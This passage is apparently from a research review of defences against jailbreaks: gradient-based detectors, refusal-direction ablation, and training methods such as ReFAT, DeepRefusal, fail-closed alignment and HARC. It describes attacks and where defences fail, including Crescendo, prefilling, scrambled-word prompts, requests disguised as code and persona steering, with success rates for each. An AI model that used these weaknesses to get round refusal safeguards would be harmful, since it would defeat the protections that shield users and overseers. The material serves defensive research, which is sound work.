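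GradSafe pairs the user's text $x$ with a short compliant reply $t$, such as "Sure", and computes the gradient for that reply. It then compares the result with $g_{\text{unsafe}}$, the average gradient from a set of known unsafe prompts:

$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x \oplus t,\, t),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the compliant reply, $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of text, and $\theta_S$ is a small set of weights for which safe and unsafe prompts differ most. Because $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is computed from single prompts and stays fixed, the experiment addresses much the same question for gradients that Bullwinkel's team addressed for activations.

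To apply GradSafe to conversations, the researchers scored windows of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They left out the model's replies because they wanted a detector that could act before the model answered. Their attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people.

On Llama-3.1-8B, windows of three messages gave an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations generated by a model, but only 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. The threshold set on the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real ones. The synthetic conversations were short, polished and about subjects such as cooking and travel, while the researchers had matched the real ones to the attacks in length.

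Some of those alarms may have been justified, since the researchers found jailbreak templates and other adversarial-looking text when they checked the WildChat sample by hand. They kept these conversations because real traffic contains them. A detector that flags nine out of ten conversations is still useless in practice. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the WildChat sample, the best version caught 51% of the attacks.

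Activation probes have a similar problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one dataset don't carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Sheta's team also tested a second family of attacks, 149 successful Crescendo conversations generated automatically. The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B for separating each family from the WildChat conversations.

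| User messages scored together | Attacks written by people | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Adding history made detection worse for both families. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages in the same window pull the gradient away from the unsafe reference. This explanation is plausible for Llama but doesn't extend to Qwen2.5-7B, where the AUROC for human-written attacks was between 0.55 and 0.59 at every window size, and scoring the full history worked best.

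Refitting the reference didn't help either. In a pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, a reference built from multi-turn attacks gave an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original. That sample is too small to show that refitting lowers the AUROC, but the pilot showed no sign of the improvement that Husieva and Alvarez found with activations.

The Crescendo figures below 0.5 mean that the attacks scored as safer than ordinary conversations. When the researchers read the successful attacks, they found neutral, formal questions that rarely stated the harmful goal. The harmful content usually appeared in the model's replies, which were not part of the detector's input. But real users sometimes write about violence or distress in ways that resemble unsafe requests.

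Crescendo was also one of the attacks where Husieva and Alvarez found the clearest growth in separation. They included the model's earlier replies in the context, and their harmless test conversations were mostly about everyday subjects. Either difference could make Crescendo easier to detect. Testing their directions on WildChat conversations, with and without the model's replies, would show how much of the separation remains.

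## Training a model to refuse by several routes

Ablating one direction is usually enough to stop a chat model from refusing, so a developer who wants redundant refusal features probably has to train for them. The obvious approach is to ablate the known refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. The number of directions the developer ablates at once determines whether the model ends up with several refusal mechanisms or just a different single one.

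### Refusing with the refusal direction removed

This approach is a form of adversarial training, in which developers look for the disturbance that most damages a model's behaviour and train the model to behave well despite it. Let $H$ be the activations on a harmful request, $y$ a refusal and $\delta$ a disturbance of limited size. The goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, H + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

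where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability. The inner search finds the worst disturbance, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses anyway.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) carries out this search inside the residual stream. For example, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues applied the disturbances at the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025). LAT needs no jailbreak prompts, but the repeated search means that each weight update takes about 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model, compared with one of each in ordinary refusal training.

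That count comes from *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, in which Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) replaced the search with an informed guess. They found that four families of jailbreak all push activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, previously successful attacks worked far less often in all three models they tested. Ablating the refusal direction should therefore imitate a jailbreak without the need to find one.

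Yu's team also argue that this ablation is close to the worst possible disturbance, because refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top for damage when compared with 99 random vectors. Random vectors are a weak control, and the experiment that reset the component is better evidence.

Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations, plus 150 harmless prompts from XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark. On harmful requests it removes the refusal component $R$ from every layer with probability $p$:

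$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\,p\,\log f_\theta(y \mid x,\, H - R)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log f_\theta(y \mid x,\, H)$$

Training changes the activations, so the researchers recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs without ablation. The table gives attack success on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three judges.

| Attack | Undefended | Ordinary refusal training | LAT | ReFAT |
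|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text optimised with the model's gradients | 27.1% | 28.3% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 29.9% | 29.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| None | 10.4% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 7.6% |

Additional standard refusal training barely changed how often the three attacks succeeded. ReFAT's clearest advantage is against ablation, the attack it trained on, while LAT did better against optimised text. The judges also counted 7.6% of ReFAT's answers to plain harmful requests as harmful (last row), so much of its remaining 10% to 13% attack success rate may not be due to the attacks. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B started out weaker and gained more. With ReFAT, ablation's success rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Scores on general-knowledge questions stayed within a point of the originals.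 Each ReFAT update took about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass.

Some attacks still worked by getting the model to use Italian or slangy English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless instructions used to compute the direction were too uniform to cover such cases.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the disturbance less predictable. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction $\hat r$ before training and keeps it fixed, but removes it only at randomly chosen layers $l$ and tokens $t$:

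$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h_t^{(l)}$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. At the recommended $p = 0.5$, ablation happens at about a quarter of layer-token pairs. DeepRefusal also trains against prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the start of a compliant answer for the model and lets it continue. Some training examples begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to continue with a refusal.

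On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 92.5% to 0.2% for ablation, from 86.8% to 0.4% for prefilling, and from 87.1% to 0.2% for requests disguised as programming tasks. But the disguised requests still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, and ablation still succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Llama-3-8B's score for conversational quality dropped from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, a larger drop than ReFAT's, which was from 7.24 to 6.98.

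Xie's team varied $p$ on Llama-3-8B and measured how often the model refused harmless prompts.

| Ablation probability $p$ | Success of direction ablation | Success of gradient-optimised text | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0% | 49.5% |

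Protection against ablation appears abruptly between 0.3 and 0.5. One explanation is that light ablation leaves the direction in many places, so the model can still read it there without learning a substitute. Above 0.5, robustness improves little and over-refusal climbs steeply.

The two halves of DeepRefusal protect against different attacks. With $p = 0$, which leaves only the training on harmful openings, prefilling attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time and ablation attacks 77.7%. When the researchers trained with ablation but without harmful openings, ablation attacks never succeeded, but prefilling attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time. A model that can refuse without its refusal direction can still continue an answer that has already begun to comply.

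The evidence conflicts on whether to recompute the direction during training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it, as ReFAT does, ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found that the recomputed direction was unstable and often failed the usual addition and ablation tests. Yu's results show that recomputing can work, so the outcome may depend on details such as the number of prompts used for each estimate.

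DeepRefusal also did worse in an outside test. When Coalson and Hong ablated a difference-in-means direction in a DeepRefusal version of Llama-3-8B, they measured 16.0% attack success, compared with the 0.2% reported by DeepRefusal's own team. Attack success was 37.5% when they used a direction found by Refusal Direction Optimization, the gradient-based search. The two teams used different prompts, which may account for part of the gap, but the 37.5% result suggests that the model had come to rely on some other direction that a better search could find.

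### A new direction in each round

Coalson and Hong's method, fail-closed alignment, ablates every refusal direction found so far so that the model can't return to an earlier one. If one round of training ablates direction A, the model can learn to refuse through direction B. If the next round ablates only B, the model can go back to A. It could alternate like this indefinitely without developing a third mechanism, and an attack that suppressed both A and B would still succeed.

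Each round begins with a search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model. Refusal Direction Optimization starts from a difference-in-means estimate and improves it. The researchers accept a new unit-length direction if its component outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001. This threshold excludes only directions that lie almost entirely within that span, so the training has to produce any real separation between directions.

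The next step removes all the directions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ at once. They may overlap, so subtracting each one's component separately would remove the shared part more than once. For example, take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (1, 0). Subtracting both components leaves (−0.36, −0.48), which still has readings along both directions. The method therefore builds a matrix $Q_k$ whose columns are perpendicular, have length one and span the same space, and then projects:

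$$\mathrm{MFA}_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

MFA stands for multi-feature ablation. In the example, the two directions span the whole plane, so the projection leaves (0, 0).

The model then trains to refuse harmful requests while this projection acts on every layer and token. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log f_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t};\, \mathrm{MFA}_k\big)$$

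This alone would reward a model for refusing everything. A second loss, computed on harmless requests with nothing ablated, keeps the model's output close to that of the original model $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t}) \,\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})\big)$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}$, with $\lambda = 1$. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero on Gemma-2-2B, the model answered 40.8% of harmless prompts. At $\lambda = 2$ it answered 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

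Coalson and Hong repeated the three steps ten times. Training used 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 from XSTest. The original model generated nearly all the target replies, because replies in another model's style had led to higher attack success. On Gemma-2-2B, attack success fell steadily until the seventh round, by which point the average success rate of four strong attacks had dropped from 54.8% to 1.2%.

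The main evaluation covered five models and six single-prompt attacks. Two optimise text using the model's gradients or output probabilities, and a third has another model rewrite the request until it works. The other three use templates written by people, persuasive rewording and scrambled word order. The researchers generated new attacks with the first three methods for every defended model, which are much harder to withstand than reused ones. The first figure in each cell is the average attack success, and the second is the share of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

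| Model | Undefended | DeepRefusal | LAT | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% / 72% | 1.9% / 60% | 1.3% / 10% | 1.0% / 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% / 98% | 1.8% / 70% | 2.0% / 60% | 0.5% / 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% / 98% | 2.5% / 34% | 3.3% / 76% | 1.1% / 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% / 100% | 7.4% / 62% | 3.2% / 74% | 4.6% / 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% / 94% | 2.7% / 72% | 0.6% / 86% | 1.1% / 96% |

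Across all models and attacks, fail-closed alignment averaged 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The researchers left out ReFAT because it had no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results.

Fail-closed alignment improved on LAT's 2.1% by only 0.44 percentage points, which is too little to establish that it is more robust. The 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.89 points in its favour, with $p = 0.051$ after correction for several comparisons. LAT did better on the two largest models. The stronger case for fail-closed alignment is that it was similarly robust but did less damage. Its models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 77.6% for LAT, and scored 6.3 for conversational quality, compared with 5.9.

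The 88.5% figure combines XSTest with a set of everyday instructions that nearly every model answers, which raises the average. On XSTest alone, the average is 79.6%, down from 92.4% before training. LAT's average is 61.2%. The training data also included other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal could be higher on an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt.

The scrambled-word attack succeeded 21.5% of the time on the fail-closed version of Gemma-2-9B, while LAT and DeepRefusal both reduced that rate to zero. This combination of model and attack accounts for more than two-fifths of the fail-closed method's average success rate across all 30 combinations. The researchers suggest that a more capable model may be better at unscrambling the request. But the attack succeeded only 3.0% of the time on the still larger Qwen2.5-14B, and they conclude that Gemma may be an outlier.

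Each round produces a version of the model, and Coalson and Hong chose which version to report by its attack success on 50 separate prompts. They used five of the six attack families for this choice, though they prepared those attacks against the original model. The attacks were therefore not entirely new to the method, and a test with an unfamiliar family would be more convincing.

### What still refuses after ten ablations

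The best evidence for redundancy is still the 1% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B with all ten known directions ablated. The variant trained with only the latest direction ablated had a 97% attack success rate, as expected from the alternation between A and B.

The 1% is less impressive than it looks because, although the test prompts were new, the last round of training had ablated the same ten directions and rewarded the model for refusing without them. In a stricter test, Coalson and Hong searched the trained models for a new direction and ablated that. With Refusal Direction Optimization, attack success was zero for Llama 2 7B and Gemma-2-9B, 1.5% for Gemma-2-2B and 17.0% for Llama-3-8B. It ranged from 44% to 93% in the undefended models, so the improvement is large. But in Llama-3-8B, ablating the one new direction raised attack success more than ablating all ten old ones together.

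The source of the remaining refusals is also unknown. The first five directions are two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, but the last five are barely active. A separate analysis found that eight of the ten were significantly more active on harmful prompts, though a statistically significant difference can be tiny.

Coalson and Hong suggest, but do not test, that later rounds may have led to nonlinear mechanisms, such as a rule that depends on a combination of readings and can't be captured by a single direction. If they are right, the search would eventually stop finding useful directions even though these mechanisms still caused refusal, and the mechanisms might have weaknesses of their own.

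This limits the proposal. A developer can record the first five directions at each turn of a conversation, or strengthen one that fades, but cannot do either with an unidentified mechanism. The developer would know that the model refuses after ten ablations, but not which feature to watch.

In a related test, reported in the appendices, the researchers identified neurons that were important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, and set them to zero. In three of the four undefended models tested, this raised attack success to at least 85% and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, attack success did not reach that level until accuracy had fallen by about 19%.

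Coalson and Hong take this as a sign of greater redundancy. It could also mean that refusal had come to share neurons with ordinary abilities, so that removing one would damage the other. Such sharing would still help against someone who edits the weights, but it wouldn't provide independent backups. The test also judged success by how replies began, so it could count incoherent answers from a damaged model as harmful.

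### Prefilling, repeated attempts and conversations

Fail-closed training also helps against some attacks outside the main test. One attack submits randomly altered copies of a request until the model complies. After 7,200 attempts, it had succeeded on 98% of requests on Llama 2 7B and 82% on Gemma-2-2B. With fail-closed training, those rates fell to 14% and 12%. DeepRefusal did slightly better on the Gemma model, at 8%.

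Results against prefilling attacks were mixed. The average attack success rate across the five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, and for three models it was 5.5% or less. On Llama-3-8B, however, it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, even though this model had the lowest average success rate on the six main attacks. Most of the evidence for redundancy also came from this model. Its extra refusal mechanisms seem to act mainly at the start of the reply, which a prefilling attack skips.

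Coalson and Hong did not test a multi-turn attack. One of their six attacks uses a second model over several rounds, but each round produces a new single prompt. MT-Bench, the multi-turn benchmark they report, measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests. The evaluations of ReFAT and DeepRefusal also lack multi-turn attacks, so these three studies provide no direct evidence that a model trained in this way holds up in an adversarial conversation. Coalson and Hong also did not test models that reason before they reply.

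The gap matters because redundant refusal features can share a weakness. They may all depend on the model first recognising that a request is harmful. If so, a gradual conversation that prevents this recognition would leave every refusal feature inactive, however many there are. Some single-prompt failures already look like this. The researchers report that when attacks by a rewriting model still succeeded, the target model had failed to recognise the implied harm in a fictional or professional scenario. Running a gradual attack such as Crescendo against a fail-closed model, and recording the five active directions at each turn, would show whether they weaken at the same time.

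### Why refusal becomes concentrated

Ordinary safety training seems to produce concentrated refusal partly because its refusals are so alike. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced this to the first word of the reply. Most refusals open in the same way, often with "I". For a training example whose refusal starts with token $r$, the gradient of the loss on that token, taken at the model's last layer, is

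$$g = W p - w_r$$

Here $p$ holds the model's predicted probabilities for every token, $W$ holds one output vector per token, and $w_r$ is the vector for the refusal's first token. Training moves the activation against the gradient and therefore towards $w_r$. If every refusal opens with "I", training on requests about fraud, weapons and harassment pushes all their activations towards the same vector.

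Labunets measured the concentration with stable rank. For a matrix $M$ with one row per example,

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the total squared size of all the entries, and the denominator is the part of that total along the strongest single direction. If all rows lie along one line, the stable rank is 1. For a matrix that records only each refusal's first token, the formula reduces to $1/\max_k f_k$, where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. For eighty refusals, the stable rank is 1 if all of them begin with "I", 2 if half do, and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common.

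The usual method found no refusal direction in the base version of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training, but it did find one after the first stage of instruction training. In the finished model, the differences between activations on harmful prompts and the average activation on harmless prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. These differences pointed roughly in the direction that training on refusals would move the activations.

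To test the cause, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets compared the first checkpoint of each version that refused at least 60% of the time, so that all versions started from similar levels of refusal. Versions trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference-in-means direction removed less of their refusal.

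This suggests an easy change to the training data, but the study covers only one model, with a billion parameters, and the attack removed only one direction. An attacker who can edit activations could remove several. A higher rank also doesn't necessarily mean redundancy. The sixteen openings might all express a single decision to refuse, so that disabling the decision would stop all of them. Labunets calls diverse openings unlikely to be a complete defence. They may not be essential to redundancy either, since Coalson and Hong trained on each model's own refusals, which presumably kept their usual openings. None of these studies combined the two methods.

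Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. After that, the trained model's predictions stay much closer to the original model's. If the reply opens with a refusal, the rest follows naturally, so training has little left to correct. But if an attacker gets past the opening, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. In Xie's test on 100 harmful instructions, prefilling succeeded more often as the supplied opening grew longer.

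Developers can train for depth by including replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The order of training can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Over tokens 20 to 100, training in stages produced 2.7 times as much suppression as a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained in stages also withstood prefilling better.

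Training a model to refuse deeper into its reply does not necessarily give it more refusal mechanisms. Coalson and Hong tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The scrambled-word attack still succeeded 82.0% of the time, the same rate as on the undefended model, and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Success fell to zero when the researchers restored that direction while the model replied, but was still 80.0% when they added a random vector of the same size instead. The model therefore still depended on one direction, which the attack had suppressed.

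### Robustness without redundancy

Adversarial training alone doesn't spread refusal out. Abbas and colleagues expected the disturbances in LAT to do this, but found the opposite in Llama 2 7B. They split the differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. After LAT, the first two components explained about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in a version trained with disturbances to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

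The researchers then computed each version's own refusal direction, ablated it, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. The LAT version refused 16.9%, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained version 38.1%. The first two figures have overlapping margins of error, so LAT may not have made ablation more effective, but it clearly didn't give the model a backup route to refusal. Ablating the LAT version's direction also reduced refusals the most in the other two versions, which suggests that LAT produced a cleaner version of the same mechanism.

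Coalson and Hong's LAT models varied more. Ablating the difference-in-means direction gave 51.5% attack success on Llama-3-8B and 56.5% on Gemma-2-2B, but 0% on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama 2 7B it gave only 7.0%, which seems to contradict Abbas, but the two teams used different versions of LAT, and a reply that isn't a refusal doesn't always give harmful help. On Llama-3-8B, LAT kept the success rate of prompt attacks to 2.0%, yet about half of harmful requests succeeded after one direction was ablated. A low success rate for prompt attacks therefore doesn't show that a model has redundant refusal features. A developer worried only about prompt attacks might still get most of the benefit from LAT, though with more over-refusal.

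The same problem appears in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026), in which Lan, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with R2D2, a method that keeps a pool of attack prompts and updates them as the model changes. At several points during training, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without changing the model's answers to safe prompts much.

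| Training step | Success of replayed attacks | Success of attacks regenerated for that step | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

The early model looked perfectly robust because it refused everything. As it became useful again, attacks started working again. At step 250, attacks tailored to the current model succeeded about twelve times as often as a fixed set of replayed attacks, so the fixed set missed most of the model's vulnerability.

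The direction that best controlled refusal stayed in a late layer until step 100, then moved to an early one. The effective rank, another measure of how many dimensions the refusal signal occupies, remained near 1.24 throughout, so training had moved the control without adding dimensions to it. When Lan and colleagues intervened on that direction late in training, attack success fell again, but the model also refused more safe prompts. Their evidence comes from one model and one training run, and their search left out the last fifth of the layers, so it could have missed a separate mechanism there.

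## Making recognised harm lead to refusal

A model can have several refusal mechanisms and still comply with a request it registers as harmful, if an attack keeps all of them from activating. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high, which suggests a more direct repair. A developer could train the model to refuse when the harmfulness reading is high, or push it towards refusal while it runs. How well either works depends on when the model registers harm and what happens between then and its reply.

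### Harm readings during the answer

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for both directions in the model's answer as well as in the prompt. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the answer, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: ordinary answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. With $\bar h$ for each average, the new directions, scaled to length one, are

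$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

They then took readings from successful jailbreaks of three types. The table describes layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Harm reading at the prompt | Refusal reading at the prompt | Both readings during the answer |
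|---|---|---|---|
| Persona instructions | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting by a second model | Below that of harmless prompts | High | High |
| Request disguised as code | Close to harmless | Close to harmless | Moderate |

For persona instructions and rewritten requests, the harm reading was high while the model wrote the harmful answer, even where it had been low at the prompt. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm in what it is writing, but too late to refuse. This fits the earlier finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Chua and colleagues didn't test the timing directly, for example by adding the refusal direction partway through an answer.

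"Recognises" may also be too strong. The harm direction comes from subtracting benign answers from harmful ones, so it should give a high reading on harmful text whether or not the model uses that information. The researchers took each reading at the token where it peaked for that type of input, so the readings don't show how early the signal appeared. The refusal reading is even harder to interpret. Rewritten requests had a high refusal reading at the prompt and still succeeded, whereas Coalson and Hong found that all six of their attacks lowered it.

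None of the three attacks is a gradual conversation. Bullwinkel's team replayed Crescendo conversations and found that a harmful answer looked more benign as they restored more of the preceding history. If that is typical, the harm signal that returns during a single-prompt attack may be missing from the most important answers in an adversarial dialogue.

### How a persona can block refusal

A model might also form a refusal signal and then fail to act on it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) tested this with a direction for a compliant persona, where a persona is the character a model adopts in its replies. To find the direction, Zhong and Li wrote eight system prompts that told the model to answer everything in full and eight that told it to withhold information, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. They added this direction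 at layer 20 while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B processed 313 harmful prompts, then tried several ways of restoring refusal.

| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
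| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Judges classed only 42.2% of Llama's replies as harmful, even though its refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and the researchers describe these as typically incoherent or off-topic.

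Zhong and Li give most weight to the result of removing the persona direction at layer 20, but they had added it at that layer, so the removal largely undid their own intervention. The layer 22 result is more informative because two layers had already processed the added direction by then. Removing it there still brought Llama's refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Removing the persona direction at layer 24 restored refusals only partly, presumably because the layers in between had already passed on some of its effect.

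The researchers also argue that the persona acts after the refusal signal has formed, since adding the refusal direction early didn't help and adding it late did. The early test is weak evidence for this, because Llama seems to have been neither refusing nor helping. With the direction added at layer 14, one classifier flagged 98.1% of its replies as unsafe, but a second judge gave them an average score of 0.01 for usable harmful information, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers accept that adding the direction early may cause a separate failure.

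It is also debatable whether this direction represents a persona. Half of the system prompts told the model to refuse or evade, so the direction must partly concern refusing. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it isn't simply that direction reversed. The experiment shows what an added vector can do in late layers, but it doesn't show that a user's role-play has the same effect.

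*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested an actual role-play attack. On Falcon-Mamba, which unlike the other models discussed here is not a transformer, the attack succeeded 79.5% of the time when the researchers suppressed a persona direction, 38.0% when they amplified refusal, and 17.5% when they did both. On Mistral-7B, a transformer, doing both lowered attack success only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

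*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports a cosine similarity of +0.65 between its persona direction and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Zhong and Li measured −0.18 in the same model. The two papers evidently mean different things by a persona direction. Suppressing the direction with a similarity of +0.65 would also remove a good part of the refusal signal.

### How HARC trains the connection

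Chua and colleagues based a training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), on their measurements. It uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here about 1% of the model's size.

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. For harmful and harmless prompts, the losses are

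$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

with the margin $m$ set to 0.5. These are hinge losses, which stop pushing once a reading is on the right side of its limit. If a harmful prompt has readings of 0.6 and 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal reading. HARC applies the same losses to the answer, using the average activation over its first 32 tokens and the two answer directions. Two further losses teach the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. The one that preserves harmless answers has ten times the weight of the others.

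The hinge loss raises both readings on harmful prompts and lowers both on harmless ones, so the model learns that they go together in the training data. The formula doesn't make one reading depend on the other, and the researchers describe the coupling as indirect. The loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a high harm reading would still trigger refusal when an attack has pushed the refusal reading down.

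The method has to choose which layers to train. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the four directions nearly coincide, so there is little to connect. Chua and colleagues score each layer $\ell$ by

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \big(1 - |\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1 - |\cos(v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})|$$

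The first two factors are large when harm and refusal are separate at the prompt and in the answer. The last two are large when each concept keeps a similar direction from prompt to answer. Because the score is a product, a layer ranks low if any one factor is small. Training starts with the two highest-ranked layers and expands to four, which were layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen.

Training shifts the activations, so HARC recomputes the directions every 200 steps. It mixes 70% of each old direction with 30% of the new one, then rescales the result. Newly computed directions had worked for ReFAT but failed in DeepRefusal's tests, where they were unstable. Blending should reduce that instability, but HARC did not test how much the blending contributes.

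### What HARC improved

Chua and colleagues report that the mean attack success rate fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen2.5-7B. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted 1 from the mean score and divided by 4, so these figures are not the share of attempts that succeeded. A result of 0.10 could mean that 10% of the answers were fully harmful, or that 40% contained only a warning or some general information, with clean refusals making up the rest in either case.

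| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
| Persuasive rewording | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Request disguised as code | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |

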